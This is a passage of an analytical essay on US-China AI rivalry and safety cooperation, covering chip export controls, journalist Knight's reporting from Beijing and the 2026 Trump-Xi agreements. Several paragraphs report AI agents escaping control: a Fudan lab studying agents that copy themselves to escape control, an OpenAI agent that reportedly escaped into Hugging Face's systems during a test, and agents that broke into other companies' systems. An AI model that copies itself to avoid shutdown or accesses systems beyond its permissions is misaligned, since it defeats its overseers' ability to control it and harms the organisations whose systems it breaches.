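Knight grants that limits on chips give the United States an advantage for now. Feith thinks computing power will probably decide the competition. Citing estimates by the Institute for Progress, he told the Senate that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Chhabra had made a similar case six months earlier, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that Washington could control.

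Feith's clearest example of success is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips. Since 2019 the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep the machines out of China, and Chinese companies still cannot make the most advanced chips at scale. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said the race would be much tighter if China had the chips as well as the talent and energy. He is probably right in the short run, since Chinese companies openly complain of shortages.

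The controls have large gaps, though. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The range was wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centers without importing anything. Feith sees the smuggling as a sign that the controls hurt, and people don't usually smuggle what they can buy legally. But if a third of China's computing power was smuggled in, the controls have restricted China much less than they would have if fully enforced.

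Critics also argue that restrictions push China to develop its own technology. Michigan Public's report says American curbs have done this and intensified the race. Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable restrictions. He also told the committee that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in December 2025, yet China had received none by April. He thought resistance in Beijing might explain this as much as American licensing rules did, because some officials there may want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips.

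This shows that the controls did not create China's ambition, but they may still have made Chinese companies and officials pursue it harder. A government can want self-reliance for years and still spend more on it after a supplier cuts it off. Feith's list of industries is also some of the best evidence for Knight's view. If China caught up in solar panels, batteries and cars, the United States should be slow to assume it will never catch up in chips. Feith himself says export controls are no substitute for American innovation. He and Knight differ mostly over how long the controls can remain effective, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

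## Safety as a reason to cooperate

The dispute over export controls depends on who is ahead and for how long. Knight's case for cooperating on safety depends much less on that, because an AI system that goes wrong can do damage abroad whichever country built it. He gave this argument more weight as AI systems became able to act on their own. In 2023 he was wary of much of the talk about AI's dangers, especially warnings that it might wipe out humanity.

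### His doubts in 2023

Knight told Carnegie Council that the success of ChatGPT had "flipped upside down" the debate about AI ethics. People who had long worried about bias and misinformation were losing attention to people who warned of superintelligence, and the British government was about to hold an international summit largely about long-term risks. He thought this might suit companies, because the nearer harms were the ones they could be held to account for. One of his examples was persuasion. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and he saw no reason a company couldn't use the same process to make a chatbot good at selling a product or a political position.

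Knight said that nobody could disprove the larger danger, but he thought much of the discussion had become "a bit performative" and wanted more detail. If a model tried to deceive people in an experiment, for example, he wanted to know whether this was a real problem or one that developers could easily fix. He also thought it wrong that companies called their technology the most powerful in history and then kept outsiders from examining it. The US government saw AI as a strategic asset and was reluctant to regulate it, which reminded him of its approach to self-driving cars, another industry it wanted to see grow.

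Even so, he already liked the idea of cooperating with China. In *Chinese and US Scientists Are Equally Unsettled by AI*, his WIRED newsletter from that June, Knight (2023) asked how the two "techno-frenemies" might draw up rules together. Sam Altman had just told an audience in Beijing that China should help to shape AI's guardrails. The web version, Wired's *Good News! China and the US Are Talking About AI Dangers* (2023), had a summary line calling it "something nice" that the countries were sharing views, wherever readers stood on "the doomsday debate".

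### What he found in Beijing

Before his trip in June 2026, Knight had noticed much more AI safety research coming out of China. *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* describes a conference with sessions on subjects from humanoid robots to recursive self-improvement, in which models could rewrite their own code and keep getting better indefinitely. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of modern cryptography, attended. Knight told WIRED's podcast that cybersecurity and the safety of AI agents were major themes. Researchers seemed worried about "exactly the same thing" as Americans, that hackers would misuse AI systems and that the systems themselves would get out of control. Safety also came up when Knight visited laboratories and companies.

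Knight says people in China care less about AGI and more about what AI can do for a business or a person. Many quickly adopted OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent act on a user's behalf, and then saw how it could go wrong. An agent that misbehaves is a worse product, so safety and commercial success go together. He thinks the Trump administration at first saw safety as "woke" and as a source of too much regulation.

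The profit motive is a good safeguard against failures that customers notice, but a poor one against misuse. A company will lose business if its agent deletes a client's files, but it will lose much less if a stranger uses its model to attack a hospital in another country.

Open-weight models make misuse harder to prevent. When the podcast's host asked how they fitted with China's interest in safety, Knight replied that China controls what models can say and that anyone who puts one online has to be careful. But someone abroad can download a Chinese model, run it where China's rules don't apply and train away its safeguards. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) sees the growing popularity of these models as a sign of how little developers' own safeguards can do.

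### What a "Chernobyl moment" would look like

Stephen Casper's phrase refers to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union. Fallout drifted across Europe, and Sweden raised the alarm before the Soviet government admitted the accident. The comparison suggests an AI accident that crosses borders and that the people responsible are slow to report. Knight's two examples fit this description to different degrees.

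His first example, a financial crash, came up in conversations with Chinese researchers. Trading firms already use software that buys and sells faster than people can follow. More capable systems may be harder to understand, and they could react to one another in unexpected ways, each selling because the others are selling. Automated trading partly caused the plunge in American share prices in May 2010, which mostly reversed within about half an hour. Both governments would want to avoid a worse crash, but each can do a lot on its own, such as requiring stock exchanges to halt trading when prices fall too fast.

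The risk that an AI agent's hacking causes an international incident is a better reason to cooperate. The country whose systems it breaks into may mistake the intrusion for an attack by a foreign government and retaliate before anyone has worked out what happened. Neither the US nor China can remove this danger alone. Knight also visited a laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai that studies whether agents might copy themselves to other systems to escape control.

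During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an open model from China's Z.ai helped to contain it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a Beijing university, cites this as evidence that international cooperation matters. The incident is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone can download the model without an agreement between governments. OpenAI and Hugging Face are also both American, so there was little risk of a diplomatic crisis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) uses the episode to argue against simple accounts of the rivalry, but accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws for an attacker to exploit later.

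Knight's view of which dangers matter most has changed less than his view of how much cooperation matters. He said on the podcast that accidents of this kind are still "more the concern than the idea of AI taking over". The technology has changed most. In 2023 he had heard experts point out that language models had no goals of their own. By 2026 people were giving agents goals, and some of those agents had broken into other companies' systems. These incidents provided some of the details he had wanted about how AI misbehaves.

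Accidents and takeovers are harder to separate than his remark suggests. An agent that copies itself to avoid being shut down is an accident, but it is also an early form of the takeover some people fear. Knight himself mentions the worry that systems could improve themselves in unpredictable ways. Which danger comes first matters for policy, because a hotline is useful only while someone can still stop the system. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China on which they argued, as private experts, that loss of control is one of the most consequential risks of our time. If they are right, the two countries may have to agree on limits before anyone builds a system that no one can stop, which is much harder to negotiate than a hotline.

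### What cooperation could include

Knight's most concrete proposal is a line of communication for emergencies, like those that armed forces have. If one country's AI system began attacking another country's networks, its government could use the line to explain that the attack was a mistake. A good precedent is the treaty that governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident, which requires countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect others.

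A government that had ordered an AI agent to hack another country could use an AI hotline to call the attack a mistake. The nuclear treaty mostly avoids this problem because nobody would blow up their own reactor to harm a neighbor, whereas governments do hack each other. A hotline message would be believable only if it came with something an attacker would be reluctant to give, such as records of what the agent had done or help in shutting it down.

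Many researchers told Knight that they hoped for a broader agreement between the governments. He supports "rules of the road" for AI, but found it hard to predict how negotiations would turn out. He also wants researchers and companies to work together. One Chinese researcher he met had built a benchmark that tests how well AI models can hack. The researcher wanted American companies to take part, but it was unclear how they could. US restrictions also prevented American academics from working with him.

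A shared test would let both countries measure a danger in the same way. But a good test of hacking ability can also help a developer improve that ability, and a company that tests a competitor's model learns its weaknesses. These worries exist even within one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. An American and a Chinese company would probably find it harder to agree, especially while American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models.

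Knight also named mistrust over hacking. The two countries have hacked each other for years without agreeing on rules, so they have very little cooperation on cybersecurity to build on. According to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem. In Washington, Bessent has called an American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. That fear has some basis, since Washington also justified its chip controls on security grounds.

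Thorbecke thinks the talks can succeed without trust. Each side only has to see enough of what the other fears, and how it is responding, to keep suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration". That would also address Knight's earlier worry that a race can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a less demanding option, which it calls AI safety "in parallel". Each country develops its own rules and borrows useful ones from the other. Chinese regulators have built a system for labeling AI-generated content, set strict rules for companion chatbots and begun to develop safeguards for agents. Much of China's approach conflicts with American ideas of free speech, but parts of it could be worth adapting. This option needs no treaty and avoids the restrictions on joint research, because anyone can read a published rule. It cannot replace a hotline,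 though, because borrowed rules would not help either government explain an attack that is already under way.

### How far to trust the impression from Beijing

Knight's claim that researchers in both countries share the same worries rests largely on what people told him or said in public. Such statements are hard to interpret in China. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that people who understand the system generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may be repeating an official message. People can debate more honestly when the leadership has not made up its mind. They may be losing that freedom on AI safety because Xi himself now calls for cooperation, and a researcher's agreement with him is weak evidence of what that researcher believes.

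The growth in published Chinese research on AI safety, which Knight noticed before his trip, supports his claim better than the conversations do. A laboratory that spends months testing how agents escape control has put money and effort into the question, and scientists elsewhere can check its results.

The people Knight met at sessions on the safety of agents were likely to be worried about it already, and the Chinese public is much more optimistic. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries cited in The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?*, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. This doesn't contradict Knight, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want to prevent a disaster. But it suggests that public pressure for safety may be weaker in China than in the United States.

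The Chinese industry may also be less committed than the researchers. As late as December, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) said that safety was becoming harder for Chinese AI companies "to treat as a sideshow", which implies that many had been doing so. Knight's visits to companies are some evidence against this, though a company has good reason to tell a journalist that it takes safety seriously.

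### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks on AI had lapsed by the time Trump and Xi took them up. American and Chinese delegations met in 2024 in Geneva, where the Chinese side complained of US "restrictions and pressure". According to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, neither side said whether they would meet again, and the talks then stopped for two years.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Trump told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and when asked which ones, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). In July, former US officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security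 interests*, 2026). That argument may persuade skeptics in Washington, but it will do little to reassure Beijing.

The first dialogue took place in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, it was part of a round of trade talks. Two weeks earlier, Thorbecke had warned against this, writing that the economic contest must not turn the gravest risks into bargaining chips.

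Later that month, Xi visited Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" (SI), the administration's term for AI. The SI Dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November. The White House also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

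The incident channel is close to what Knight described on the podcast about a month earlier. Its value will depend on details that neither government has made public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a clear threshold, a government could decide that an embarrassing failure by one of its leading companies was too small to report.

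On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This falls short of the joint testing Knight wants, but could lead to it. Companies that use similar methods can at least compare their results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

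The most specific result was about military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he spoke of "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. The difference matters because some missile defenses already have to fire faster than a person can decide. In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a similar commitment about nuclear weapons, which few people in either government would want a machine to control.

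Neither country can easily check whether the other keeps this promise. An air strike looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the target for an hour or approved it with one click. Limits on building powerful models would be even harder to verify. Countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but a model is a file that people can copy and hide, so inspectors would probably need access to data centers and records of how companies use their chips. Neither government has announced any such arrangement. The hotline and the exchange of testing methods need much less checking, which may be why the two sides agreed on them first.

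Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
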